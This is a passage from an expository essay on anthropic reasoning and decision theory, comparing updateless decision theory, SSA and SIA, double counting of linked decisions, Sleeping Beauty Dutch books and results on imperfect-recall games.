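The exceptions are cases where something real depends on the l-zombie's answer. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega acts on tails according to what you would have said on heads. In the million-person problem, the one person Omega picks on tails reasons as you would have and reaches the same answer. If that answer is H, humanity dies in that world. Benja concludes that you can't simply update and ignore the worlds in which Omega picked someone else.

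Benja thinks the argument is even stronger if there are no l-zombies, which would be the case if every possible experience occurs somewhere, as it might in a large enough universe. The version of you that hears the question would then exist in the tails worlds too, and its choice would have effects there.

The ranking of the plans doesn't depend on linked decisions, since unanimous T beat every mixed plan. But you still have to get from "this is the best plan for all of us" to "this is what I should do". If the others' answers have no connection with yours, your answer matters only when Omega asks you. Let *q* be the probability that all 999,999 others would choose H. By the original weights, your H adds 1/1000 × *q* to humanity's chance of survival, through the heads world, and your T adds 999/1000 × 1/1,000,000, through the tails worlds in which Omega picks you.

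H is then the better choice if *q* is greater than about 1/1000. If the others decide independently, each would have to be more than 99.9993% likely to choose H. Updating gives the same threshold, because being asked multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same factor. Without the link, updating therefore makes no difference to the choice, as in Neal's analysis of the marbles. You would probably still choose T, but only because a single T among the others would make your H useless. The argument from l-zombies, by contrast, depends on the link.

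Defenders of UDT can reply that the case for updating also depends on the link between the deciders' answers. The $910 calculation assumes that if you say yea on tails, the other eight deciders do too. But if you can infer their answers from yours, you can also infer the answer of the sole decider on heads, who is someone else nine times out of ten. Someone who updates and says yea relies on the link only in the cases where they are a decider. Including the other cases lowers the average for yea from $910 to $550.

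This is a strong reply, but the link only establishes what would happen in the cases the updater leaves out, not how much those cases should count once you know you aren't in one of them. A decider can agree that another sole decider would have given the same answer and still object that the organizer didn't pick that other person alone. To meet this objection, Benja needs the further premise that the reasoning would lead to "I have been picked" even where nobody had picked you, so you can't use that conclusion to set worlds aside. This premise is easier to dispute than the link, because the person in the room, unlike an l-zombie, really has heard the organizer.

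### Values and beliefs

UDT's implications also depend on what people value. A reader of Benja's post described someone who cares only about what happens in worlds they inhabit. In the counterfactual mugging, such a person should choose H even under SUDT, because they don't care what happens in the tails world. Benja accepted this, since a decision theory takes people's values as given, but doubted that such values explain why people want to update. Reinterpreting updating as a preference fails when your choice determines whether you exist, because you then need a value for outcomes in which you don't exist, and updating doesn't provide one.

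Selfishness is a more serious difficulty. If somebody copies a selfish person, each copy cares more about itself than about the other. But a UDT agent ranks whole outcomes, so both of its copies have the same preferences. In the discussion of the post, Dai gave this as a reason to doubt whether UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly. Dai (2023) still listed selfish values as an open problem, along with how humans, who can't read their own source code, should work out whose decisions are linked to theirs. By then Dai was unsure whether UDT was on the right track at all. The question of whose decisions are linked also arises in Psy-Kosh's problem, but selfishness doesn't, because everyone there wants the largest donation.

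UDT is a rule for acting, and its defenders disagree about what it implies for belief. Benja thinks that in the million-person problem it is right to believe that the coin landed heads, but wrong to use that credence in the expected utility calculation. AlephNeil also holds that questions about probability have answers whatever one's decision theory, at least once the agent's plan is fixed. For Sleeping Beauty, AlephNeil imagines that each waking happens at a random time between 8 and 9 a.m. and that the room has a clock. If Beauty sees 8:17, she learns that one of her wakings happened at 8:17. This is twice as likely if she wakes twice, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. AlephNeil concedes that there are other ways to assign these probabilities, including one that gives 1/2.

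Other defenders doubt that any question about belief remains once the plan is settled, and some interpret the weights as degrees of caring. Benja holds that a decider in the ten-person problem can say the coin is 90% likely to have landed tails, accept the side bet, and still answer "nay".

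## The case for updating on being the decider

Benja's answer accepts the first step of the calculation that leads to $910, which is that a decider should be 90% confident of tails. People who favour updating would add that this step needs no theory of anthropics. In *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, cousin_it calls the news that you are a decider "just your regular kind of information". On this view, the news is evidence about the coin, just as the colour of the ball was evidence about the urn.

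### Scoring the deciders' forecasts

Suppose the ten people play 1,000 rounds, half of them heads and half tails. Person 4 becomes a decider in 450 of the tails rounds and 50 of the heads rounds. On each of these 500 occasions, person 4 states a probability *p* for tails and then pays a penalty equal to the square of the error, which is (1 − *p*)² if the coin landed tails and *p*² if it landed heads. The total is

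450 × (1 − *p*)² + 50 × *p*²

This comes to 125 if *p* is 1/2 and 45 if *p* is 9/10, the value that minimizes it. In the 500 rounds in which person 4 isn't a decider, the coin landed heads 450 times, so the best forecast for tails is 1/10. Over all 1,000 rounds, person 4's total penalty is 90 if they update and 250 if they ignore the evidence and say 1/2 every time.

One of cousin_it's readers objected that the deciders as a group learn nothing. Every round has a group of deciders, and they are always told that they are deciding, so the probability of tails given the group's evidence is still 1/2. That is the best forecast if each round counts once, however many deciders it has. But the group's evidence is only that somebody is a decider, which was certain from the start, while person 4 has the more specific evidence that person 4 is a decider. Counting people or counting rounds also makes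 no difference to person 4's record, because person 4 makes at most one forecast per round.

The argument from calibration is stronger in Psy-Kosh's problem than in Sleeping Beauty, the case philosophers discuss most. Beauty makes two forecasts on tails, so scoring each waking favours a credence of 1/3 in heads, while scoring each experiment favours 1/2. Another reader made the same point about her bets, where the better figure depends on whether her decisions are rewarded separately or together.

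A third reader separated the evidence from the decision. Suppose the organizer gives each decider a rock, and an outsider opens one of the ten doors at random before choosing for everyone. As calculated earlier, yea is worth an average of $910 if the person behind the door has a rock and $190 if not, while nay is worth $700 either way. An outsider who chooses yea only after seeing a rock raises an average of 1/2 × $910 + 1/2 × $700 = $805, which is $105 more than by always choosing nay.

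The evidence is therefore worth $105 to somebody who can act on it whichever way it turns out. The ten people can't collect that money, because anyone who learns that they are not a decider has no vote.

Person 4 is like the outsider who opens a door at random, because the organizer would have told person 4 "you are not a decider" if that had been true. If a host instead always chose a door with a rock behind it, the outsider would learn nothing from seeing the rock.

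### The likelihood of "I observe x"

Carlsmith (2022) thinks that any theory of anthropics has to get cases of this kind right. In an example from *A Stranger Priority*, one of ten people wears a red jacket if a coin lands heads, and all ten do if it lands tails. Before the lights come on, you should surely give heads and tails equal credence and think yourself equally likely to be any of the ten. You then see that your jacket is red, which was ten times as likely on tails. If your credence in tails stays at 1/2, you have failed to learn from what you saw.

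Carlsmith also uses Bostrom's argument that science depends on such updates. In a large enough universe, somebody will make every possible observation, including the misleading ones produced by faulty instruments and chance. "Somebody sees this reading" is then certain on every theory. To prefer one theory to another, a scientist has to treat "I see this reading" as evidence for theories on which the reading is more common.

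In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni derives the likelihoods from more basic questions. Let *w* be a world with *N* observers, of whom *n* observe *x*. For me to observe *x* in that world, I must exist there and be one of those *n* observers. So

P(I observe *x* | *w*) = P(I exist | *w*) × Σ P(I am observer *i* | I exist, *w*)

where the sum covers only the observers who observe *x*. Suppose that "I" refers to a first-person perspective, and that without further information this perspective is equally likely to belong to any observer in the world. Each term in the sum is then 1/*N*, and there are *n* of them, which gives

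P(I observe *x* | *w*) = P(I exist | *w*) × *n*/*N*

Broad-class SSA and SIA differ only in the first factor. Under SSA that factor is 1, so the likelihood is *n*/*N*. Under SIA it is proportional to *N*, so the likelihood is proportional to *n*.

The black beard from earlier illustrates the two factors. The only person on heads has one, as does one person in ten on tails. Under broad-class SSA, the likelihoods are 1 × 1/1 on heads and 1 × 1/10 on tails, so the beard favours heads by 10 to 1. Under SIA, my existence was ten times as likely on tails, which exactly offsets the smaller chance of a black beard.

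In Psy-Kosh's problem, the same ten people exist however the coin lands, so the chance of existing cancels whether or not one counts existence as evidence. That leaves the chance of being a decider given that one exists, which is 1/10 on heads and 9/10 on tails.

One could reject the second factor by saying that I was never going to be anyone except the observer I am. This leads to the minimal reference class, for which DiGiovanni has some sympathy. On this view, somebody was going to be a decider, and no lottery assigned me to that position. But that is hard to accept in the case of person 4, who existed before the toss and faced a known chance of becoming a decider. The minimal class also leaves the odds unchanged only if we treat the deciders' evidence as exactly alike. If the evidence is "I am person 4 and I am a decider", somebody has it in nine of the ten tails worlds and one of the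 ten heads worlds, so even this version of SSA gives tails a probability of 9/10.

### Carlsmith's preference for SIA

Updaters can reach 90% in Psy-Kosh's problem with either SIA or SSA. The two assumptions give different answers in cases where the number of people varies, and in those cases Carlsmith prefers SIA.

One reason is that SSA can make you confident about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Suppose you are the only person who exists, and God will create a million others, all in jackets of a different colour from yours, if the coin lands heads, and nobody if it lands tails. Under SSA with a reference class that includes everyone, you should be almost certain that the coin will land tails, since you would otherwise be a tiny fraction of the class. By the same reasoning, you could expect a boulder to swerve away from a puppy because you had firmly resolved to create a trillion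 people if it didn't.

SSA also distinguishes between cases that seem alike. In one, God puts ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. After an hour, God kills the people in blue if a coin landed heads and the person in red if it landed tails. In the other, God creates only the person in red on heads and only the nine in blue on tails. In both cases, you are alive in the dark and don't know your jacket's color. SIA gives a 10% chance that it's red in both cases. SSA gives 10% if God killed the others but 50% if God never made them. Carlsmith can't see why this difference should matter.

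Another complaint is that nobody has explained what a reference class is or what would make one correct. Carlsmith arrives at SIA without one, by picturing a hat that holds all the possible people with exactly your evidence. A world with *n* such people takes *n* draws from the hat, so your chance of existing with that evidence is proportional to *n*, and observers with different evidence don't affect the calculation. Carlsmith admits that the metaphysics of this picture is suspicious and that the picture makes little sense if the hat is infinite. SIA also allows a philosopher to favour one cosmology over another, without doing any experiments, merely because it contains more observers. Carlsmith counts this as a bad result but thinks we should consider accepting it.

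DiGiovanni finds the two-step derivation more principled than Carlsmith's direct one, and on balance leans towards broad-class SSA over SIA. Both writers think anthropic evidence should change one's credence in worlds, but they disagree about how.

### Fitting beliefs to bets

The main objection to these updates is that they lead to bad choices, such as saying yea. Updaters reply that a choice depends on more than a credence. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *An aside on betting in anthropics*, illustrates this with a bet that Sleeping Beauty can take each time she wakes. The bet costs her $10 if the coin landed tails, and the question is how much it must pay on heads for her to accept.

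A halfer who considers only the present waking would accept $10. She would lose money on average, because on tails she takes the bet twice and loses $20. A thirder who reasons the same way asks for $20, the break-even price, which seems to favor being a thirder if Beauty considers only the present waking. Now suppose she treats her decisions on Monday and Tuesday as linked and cares about her total winnings. A halfer then weighs a $20 loss against an equally likely win and also asks for $20, while a thirder asks for $40, as though her credence in heads were only 1/5. We therefore can't infer Beauty's credence from the price she asks for unless we also know her decision theory and her values.

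This can happen without anthropics. In *A Stranger Priority*, Carlsmith imagines that somebody has tossed a coin to decide whether to poison your sandwich. You are offered a bet in which you win $100 if it is poisoned and lose $100 if it isn't. You might refuse because money is worth less to you if you are about to die, but you would still think the chance of poison was 50%.

Carlsmith is surprised that some people change their beliefs in order to bet a particular way, when they could simply bet that way. Carlsmith compares this to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One holds a small sum, and a predictor puts a fortune in the other only if it expects you to leave the small sum behind. If you can see the fortune and still think you should take only one box, Carlsmith advises doing so, rather than adopting principles that imply you can't see what is inside. Likewise,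 a decider who thinks that nay is right can say nay while remaining 90% confident of tails.

DiGiovanni adds that no single credence would give good choices for everyone. We can see this by changing who receives the money in Psy-Kosh's problem while keeping the deciders' answers linked.

| Who receives the money | Best plan beforehand | Choice at 9/10 for tails | Choice at 1/2 for tails |
|---|---|---|---|
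| The charity | Nay ($700 against $550) | Yea ($910 against $700) | Nay ($700 against $550) |
| Each decider personally, if all are selfish | Yea ($455 against $350) | Yea ($910 against $700) | Nay ($700 against $550) |

If the money goes to charity, a decider who refuses to update follows the best plan, and one who updates departs from it. The reverse is true if the deciders keep the money. Someone who chose credences for their practical results would therefore have to be 50% confident of tails in the first case and 90% in the second, although the coin, the organizer and the evidence are the same. They would also have to change their credence in tails if they stopped accepting EDT, because updating does no harm to someone who takes the other deciders' answers as fixed.

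Some deciders are neither wholly selfish nor perfectly linked to the others. In DiGiovanni's red-jacket example, everybody in red may take a bet that costs them $1 on tails and pays them something on heads. Ten people wear red on tails and only one on heads, so the group breaks even if the bet pays $10. Suppose you keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and care about everyone's winnings, but think that your answer settles the answers of only about four of the other nine. You then count a loss of $5 on tails and accept any payment above $5, which can be less than the group needs to break even. If you updated and counted only your own money, you would ask for $10.

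DiGiovanni knows of no other subject on which people's beliefs about the world should depend on their values in this way. This is a strong argument against anyone who adopts a credence of 1/2 so that the charity gets its $700. It doesn't apply to Benja, who chooses nay on the basis of the plan and doesn't change the credence.

DiGiovanni later developed the point into a general view about method. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game at a casino but can't work out the odds. The friend feels strongly that playing is the right choice, and concludes that the winning outcomes must be more probable. This is backwards, because beliefs and values are supposed to give us reasons for our preferences, which give us reasons for our choices. A conviction about what to choose therefore can't justify the beliefs behind it.

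Such a conviction may still help us find reasons we had overlooked. DiGiovanni also considers whether it could be evidence of good reasons that nobody can yet put into words, but thinks this evidence is weak because we rarely find out whether such convictions were right. Someone who wants to avoid a bad pattern of choices can make a commitment instead of changing their beliefs. The ten people could promise one another to say nay, and each could keep the promise without forming a new opinion about the coin.

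The method counts against arguing that the coin must still be 50% likely to have landed tails because nay is right. It is less effective against nay itself, which rests on a calculation of what the charity receives rather than a bare conviction. DiGiovanni would dispute that calculation on other grounds, because it concerns a pattern of choices across several situations and a decider is in only one. For the same reason, DiGiovanni suspects the method undermines most Dutch book arguments, which criticize people's beliefs or preferences by showing that they would accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

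### Whether beliefs must earn their place

The opposing view, which DiGiovanni calls pragmatism, is that there is no standard for judging a belief that guides no action. On this view, the only reason to endorse one rule for updating over another is that you choose your acts by it and it leads you to choose well. DiGiovanni quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who accepts that principles such as simplicity can help set the probabilities an EDT agent starts from, but denies that updating is one of those principles.

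Pragmatists can also explain the argument from calibration in their own terms. Person 4's penalties are payoffs, so a plan can account for them like any others. The best plan is to report 9/10 if the penalties add up over deciders, and 1/2 if each round counts once. UDT recommends each report in its own case without changing the weights on worlds. The pragmatist can then ask why the belief in 90% is still needed.

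A reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly suggested that a probability is a score under some convention. The question would then be which convention suits which purpose, and a selfish person and an altruist could use the same convention but make different choices. Carlsmith had replied to the pragmatist by distinguishing what you bet from what you expect to see when you step out of the room and look at the coin. He also raises the possibility that an expectation is itself a small bet, with pleasure or disappointment as the stakes, but answers only "Maybe, maybe".

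DiGiovanni responds that beliefs are basic to an agent. On this view, we first work out how confident we are in various claims about the world, by checking them against principles we accept on reflection, and then act on the results. To test whether beliefs need a practical justification, DiGiovanni imagines a life that consists of a single decision, with no long run of bets and no chance of being exploited. If beliefs were justified only by how well we bet in the long run or avoid exploitation, it shouldn't matter what we believed in that life, and DiGiovanni doubts that many people would accept this.

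DiGiovanni also sees no principle behind Christiano's position. If simplicity can count in favour of a prior without first being justified by how well it does in bets, other epistemic principles should also be able to count in favour of an update rule. The pragmatist's arguments need a basic principle of this kind too, such as that a person's choices at different times ought to be consistent.

Psy-Kosh's problem gives this reply some support. Comparing the plans requires giving the coin an even chance of landing tails, and the pragmatist treats this as an ordinary belief based on what we know about coins. We also know how the organizer picks deciders, and the 90% follows from these two facts. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for people who would drop talk of credences and simply act as they would have committed themselves to act. They still need credences to work out which commitments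 to make, and those credences may also depend on anthropic questions.

However, the reply supports only the belief. To justify answering yea, one must also multiply the 90% by the payoffs of a joint decision. DiGiovanni defends this step for a decider who has made no prior commitment, arguing that a choice should reflect both how likely each world is and what one's decision influences in it. Over the hundred rounds described earlier, answering yea costs the charity $15,000. DiGiovanni would have the ten people commit to nay if they could, but thinks that someone who first meets the problem as a decider never had the chance to. DiGiovanni also concedes that this argument can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that choices should be best ex ante.

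Agents who can modify themselves have reason to stop updating, so in time most agents may descend from ones that stopped. One of DiGiovanni's readers thought it strange that updating should be correct if hardly anybody will do it. DiGiovanni answered that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them not to, which gives agents whose predecessors didn't bind them no reason to stop updating.

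Critics of updating also make concessions. *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* argues that EDT agents who update on what they observe make a "surely-avoidable" accounting error, and that updating on a mathematical proof can cause a similar one. But Finnveden admits that a limited reasoner can't avoid these errors just by keeping its prior fixed, because it has no complete prior to keep. A person can give a probability when asked, but a full set of such answers would contain many contradictions. To turn them into a usable prior, the person would have to reason and learn, and Finnveden doesn't yet know how to do that without the kind of updating that causes the error.

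## Keeping the update and changing how decisions are counted

Finnveden's complaint about an accounting error suggests a position between the two sides, which is to keep the update but change how decisions are counted. A decider may be right to be 90% confident of tails and still wrong to say yea, because the mistake could be multiplying that credence by the joint effect of everyone's answers.

### The double count in Psy-Kosh's problem

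A joint yea brings the charity $300 more than a joint nay on tails and $600 less on heads. Over a hundred rounds, half of them tails, saying yea gains the charity 50 × $300 = $15,000 on tails and costs it 50 × $600 = $30,000 on heads.

The deciders' own sums come out differently. Those hundred rounds contain 450 deciders on tails, and each credits their yea with the full $300, for a total gain of $135,000. The 50 deciders on heads each count a $600 loss, for a total loss of $30,000. Together they expect to have gained the charity $105,000, or $210 per decider, which is the amount by which yea seemed to beat nay. The heads total is correct, but the tails total counts the actual $15,000 gain nine times, because all nine deciders in each tails round claim the full $300.

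So the number of deciders is counted twice, as in the paperclip bet. It raises the odds of tails to 9:1, and then each decider on tails also counts the effects of the other eight's choices as their own.

### Dividing the responsibility

Bostrom's suggestion, which Yudkowsky disliked, removes the extra entries. If nine people produce a result together, each claims a ninth of it. A decider who is 90% confident of tails then values yea, compared with nay, at

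0.9 × $300/9 − 0.1 × $600 = $30 − $60 = −$30

and says nay, as the original plan requires. In the paperclip bet, 18 copies share the gain on heads and 2 share the loss on tails, so a joint yes is worth

0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 paperclips

and the agent refuses.

The method works because updating multiplies each world's weight by the number of deciders in it, and sharing the result divides by the same number. If a joint yea gains *G*(*w*) in world *w*, which has *n*(*w*) deciders, then

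Σ P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) × *G*(*w*)/*n*(*w*) = Σ P(*w*) × *G*(*w*)

which is the value of the plan by the original weights. Rescaling the credences to add up to 1 changes the size of the answer but not its sign. The −$30 is a fifth of the −$150 that separates $550 from $700.

This method also gives the right answer for the side bet, which adds $10 to the donation for each decider who accepts on tails and subtracts $50 on heads. On tails, the nine deciders together add $90 and each counts $10 of it, so accepting is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $50 = +$4.

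Still, it is hard to say what a "share" describes. If the other eight deciders on tails are going to say yea, your nay would cost the charity the whole $1,000, so a ninth of $300 isn't the effect of your answer. Nor is it what your answer tells you about the donation. It is a bookkeeping rule that makes the deciders' sums add up to what the charity receives. The rule also needs care when the deciders are selfish and the organizer pays each of them in full. A decider who claims a ninth of their own extra $300 gets −$30 again and says nay, though yea is the better plan. To get the right answer, they must first add up what all nine gain, $2,700, and then take a ninth of that, which is an odd thing for a selfish person to do. (Armstrong avoids the choice of shares by deciding without the credence.)

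Dividing responsibility also can't give weight to a world that the evidence has ruled out. In the counterfactual mugging, someone who updates and divides responsibility gives tails a credence of zero after seeing the coin land heads. They therefore refuse to pay Omega, although they agree with UDT about the ten-person problem.

### The calculator bet

Christiano would remove the other count. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* illustrates double counting with the calculator bet, in which somebody offers you a bet on a mathematical statement X. You start with 50% credence in X. Your calculator, which gives the wrong answer at random 1% of the time, shows that X is true. Your credence rises to 99%, and it seems obvious that you should bet at those odds and no higher.

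Suppose that the universe is so large that *N* copies of you face this choice. You care about the total they win, and you treat every copy who saw "true" as choosing what you choose. The bet wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If X is true, 0.99*N* copies saw "true" and win $0.99*N* between them. If X is false, only 0.01*N* copies saw "true", and they lose $10*N*. An EDT agent that has updated to 99% calculates

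0.99 × $0.99*N* − 0.01 × $10*N* ≈ +$0.88*N*

and accepts. It would break even at odds of 99² to 1, or 9,801 to 1, so it bets as though it were about 99.99% sure. By the original weights, the same plan is worth 1/2 × $0.99*N* − 1/2 × $10*N*, a loss of about $4.50 for each copy.

Christiano thinks that an EDT agent has to give up the update, because it can't give up the count of copies. If you care about everyone like you, and your choice is linked to theirs, you have to add up the effects over all of them. An agent that starts from 50% and adds up the effects will bet at 99 to 1, because 99 times as many copies see "true" when X is true. On this view, updating describes what happens inside the calculation, and the betting odds are its output. Bostrom gets the same odds by keeping the update and dividing the bet among the copies. Each copy's share is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01,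 which is what a person with no copies would have calculated.

Christiano's readers disagreed about the diagnosis. One defended the double count, arguing that the number of copies who bet with you is a further effect of your choice. That is true, but the copies would still lose money on average over many such statements, and they cared about the total.

Another reader thought the mistake was ignoring the copies who saw "false". Suppose they bet against X by the same reasoning, and you count their choices as linked to yours. Then 99% of the copies win and 1% lose whether or not X is true, so your credence in X doesn't matter and you break even at 99 to 1. This fixes the calculator bet without changing the update. It doesn't help in Psy-Kosh's problem, because the people who aren't deciders don't give an answer.

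A third asked why the argument singled out EDT. Someone who rejects EDT but thinks their choice fixes the output of every copy of their algorithm will count the copies in the same way, so the problem seems to arise with linked decisions in general.

Another argument against combining SIA with EDT is more extravagant. You have $10 and care only about how much a charity receives. A $10 lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning $100, so it is worth $1. But you can cheaply copy yourself, and you plan to make 1,000 copies, all with the evidence you have now, if the ticket wins. SIA then multiplies the weight of winning by 1,001, which raises your credence in winning to 10.01/11, or 91%, and the ticket seems to be worth $91 to the charity. The reader who proposed this example considered it close to decisive, though it counts against SIA and EDT together rather than against either alone.

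In a comment revised in April 2026, a reader extended the objection from calculators to proofs. You give two statements, Y1 and Y2, an independent 50% chance each, and X is the claim that both are true. You prove Y1, so your credence in X rises from 25% to 50%. Elsewhere, equally many copies of you have tried to prove Y2. If X is true, both groups have found proofs and will bet on X, but if X is false, only your group has. You therefore count the stakes as twice as high when X is true, and you will risk $2 to win $1. Across the four equally likely combinations of true and false, those bets win $1 twice when both statements are true, and lose $2 once in each of the two cases where only one is true.

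In May 2026 the reader turned this into a series of bets on which you can lose money but never make any. Before you attempt your proof, a bookie offers to pay you $1.10 if your statement is true and X is false, if you agree to pay $1 if X is true. Once you have the proof, the bookie offers to pay you $0.70 if X is true, if you agree to pay $1.20 if X is false. You accept both bets, and lose $0.30 if X is true and $0.10 if your statement is true but X is false. If your statement is false, no money changes hands.

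The reader considered the argument against updating on proofs somewhat weaker than the argument against updating on observations, because it requires you to treat people who proved a different statement as linked to you. If you count only the copies who proved Y1, you bet at even odds and the problem disappears. Another reply pointed out that the same choice arises with ordinary observations, so the important question with either kind of evidence is whom you count as linked to you.

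One reader expected similar behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. If many identical programs are rewarded for their total result, a winning bet reinforces betting in 99 copies for every copy in which a losing bet discourages it. The programs could then learn to accept bets that lose money overall.

### Briggs's Dutch book

The philosopher Briggs showed in 2010 how a bookie could exploit a Beauty who follows EDT and gives heads a credence of 1/3, as SIA implies. On Sunday, before the coin toss, the bookie offers a bet that wins Beauty $15 on heads and loses her $15 on tails. At each waking, the bookie offers another bet that loses her $20 on heads and wins her $5 on tails. A few extra cents make each bet slightly favourable to her.

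The Sunday bet is fair apart from the extra cents, so Beauty takes it. When she wakes, she assumes that she will make the same choice at every waking, and that on tails she will therefore win $5 twice. She calculates

1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0

and the extra cents persuade her to accept. On heads she wins $15 and loses $20. On tails she loses $15 and wins $5 twice. She is about $5 poorer either way.

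Beauty knows the whole arrangement in advance, so the bookie isn't exploiting her ignorance of the terms. The bookie must also make the same offer at every waking, since one who came only on Mondays would reveal what day it was.

Christopher Hitchcock's earlier Dutch book, from 2004, works against a different kind of Beauty. In the Sunday bet, she loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. In each waking bet, she wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The table gives the value that each kind of Beauty, when she wakes, puts on accepting one waking bet, leaving out the extra cents.

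| Beauty's decision theory and credence in heads | Briggs's waking bet | Hitchcock's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, 1/3 | $0 | −$10 |
| CDT, 1/3 | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| EDT, 1/2 | −$5 | −$5 |
| CDT, 1/2 | −$7.50 | $0 |

A Beauty whose entry is $0 accepts for the extra cents and loses about $5 overall. The EDT thirder counts the additional waking on tails twice, in her credence and in her winnings, while the CDT halfer doesn't count it at all. The other two count it once and refuse both bets, which are worth −$5 as part of a plan. Briggs also proved, under some background assumptions, that no Dutch book of this sort works against a thirder who follows CDT or a halfer who follows EDT and uses the minimal reference class.

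EDT halfers have only limited protection. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a Dutch book against them by linking decisions that Beauties make on different but symmetric evidence. DiGiovanni denies that a sure loss counts against a Beauty who had no chance to commit herself on Sunday.

### Which pairings fit the best plan

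Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized these pairings, building on work by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates the results for a player who moves through a tree of chance events and decisions but can't always tell where in the tree they are. Points that look the same to the player form an information set. A plan gives the probability of taking each action at each information set.

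"Generalized thirding" applies the idea behind SIA to points of decision. A player in information set *I* gives each point *h* in it the credence

P(*h*) / (expected number of visits to *I*)

where P(*h*) is the probability that the plan leads to *h*. "Generalized double halving" corresponds to SSA with the minimal reference class. It gives each complete history that passes through *I* the credence

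P(history) / P(at least one visit to *I*)

so a history with nine visits gets no more weight than an equally probable history with one.

The player then considers changing an action. Under CDT, the change affects only the present point, and the player follows the plan everywhere else. Under EDT, it affects every point in the same information set. A plan is stable if the player never prefers a change.

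The central result is that a plan with the highest ex ante value is always stable for a player who combines EDT with generalized double halving. Every plan that is stable for this player is also stable for one who combines CDT with generalized thirding. If no history visits the same information set twice, exactly the same plans are stable for both players.

These results depend on conditions that real groups may not satisfy. All the decision points must belong to one player with one set of preferences, or to people who value the outcomes identically. According to DiGiovanni, EDT with the minimal reference class requires that other agents act exactly as you do if and only if they have exactly your evidence, and that you care about their payoffs as much as your own.

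Players must also be able to randomize, with an independent draw at each decision. Neal's *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* gives an example that shows why. The example reverses the payoffs in the marble problem, so that the group wins $3 for each red marble and loses $1 for each green one if everyone with a green marble says yes. Always saying yes is now worth $20. But a person with a green marble who updates to 90% confidence that most marbles are green, and expects the others to say yes, values their own yes at 0.9 × (−$12) + 0.1 × $52 = −$5.60 and refuses. Always saying yes is therefore unstable under CDT, even though it is better than always saying no. With randomizing, the best plan is to say yes about 95.5% of the time, which is worth $21.09. If the others follow this plan, someone with a green marble is indifferent between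 yes and no, so they have no reason to depart from it. Neal found it a little disappointing that they also have no positive reason to keep to it.

A plan's value is a polynomial in its probabilities, because the probability of reaching an outcome is the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead there. Suppose the player makes one action slightly more likely throughout an information set. According to a lemma that Tewolde and colleagues restate, the plan's value changes at a rate equal to the expected number of visits to that set times the value that a CDT player with generalized thirding assigns to taking the action once. No small change improves the best plan, so this player has no reason to deviate from it.

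*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* extends the approach to predictors. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time. You can model it as tossing a coin, then filling the closed box at random on heads, and on tails simulating you and copying the simulation's verdict. You decide once on heads and twice on tails, so generalized thirding gives a credence of 1/3 to your being the simulation. As the simulation, you gain the real person $1,000,000 by taking one box, and as the real person, you lose $1,000 by it. For a CDT agent, taking one box is therefore better by

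1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

The expected number of decisions is 1.5, and 1.5 × $332,667 ≈ $499,000. This equals the difference between the values of the two plans beforehand, $750,000 and $251,000.

The method also covers more complicated links, such as a twin whose choices resemble yours without matching them exactly. But it requires the other agent's behaviour to change continuously with the probabilities in your plan. If a predictor's behaviour jumps at a threshold, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs about your location make CDT agree with the best plan.

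### Fitting the best plan without finding it

A player can be content with a bad plan as well. We can treat the ten-person problem as a game for one forgetful player, whom the organizer asks once on heads and nine times on tails. If the plan says yea with probability *p*, its value is

1/2 × ($100*p* + $700(1 − *p*)) + 1/2 × ($1,000*p*⁹ + $700(1 − *p*)⁹)

Always saying nay, worth $700, and always saying yea, worth $550, are both stable for CDT with a 90% credence in tails, because a lone dissenter on tails would reduce the donation to nothing. A third stable plan is to say yea with a probability of about 71.3%. A decider who updates then expects a donation of about $70 from either answer and has no reason to change, yet the charity receives only about $160 on average, the lowest amount for any probability of saying yea.

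If all the deciders count as having the same evidence, an agent who follows EDT with the minimal reference class chooses nay here. The agent weighs heads and tails equally and compares all the deciders answering yea with all of them answering nay.

The absent-minded driver, an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, isolates the difficulty. A driver passes two junctions that look alike and can't remember at the second whether they have passed the first. In one version, leaving at the first junction is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The best plan is to drive past both. But suppose a CDT driver's plan is to leave. With that plan, they reach only the first junction. They reason that if they drove on just this once, they would leave at the second junction, as planned, and get 0 instead of 1, so they leave at the first.

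An EDT driver with the minimal reference class compares leaving at both junctions with driving past both, and drives on. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each junction, the plan is worth

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*² × 2 = 1 − *p* + 2*p*²

This falls from 1 to 0.875 at *p* = 1/4, then rises to 2. A CDT driver who starts from "leave" sees only the fall.

EDT avoids this trap because it changes all the decisions in one information set together. It can still fail when the player needs to change what they do in two different information sets. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which the value of a plan is 5*lrx* + *ry*, where *l* and *r* are the probabilities of choosing L and R in one information set, which also has a third option, and *x* and *y* are the probabilities of choosing X and Y in another. Always choosing R and Y is worth 1. If Y is certain, R is the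 best choice, and if R is certain, Y is the best choice, so changing either one alone doesn't help. But choosing L and R half the time each, and always choosing X, is worth 5/4.

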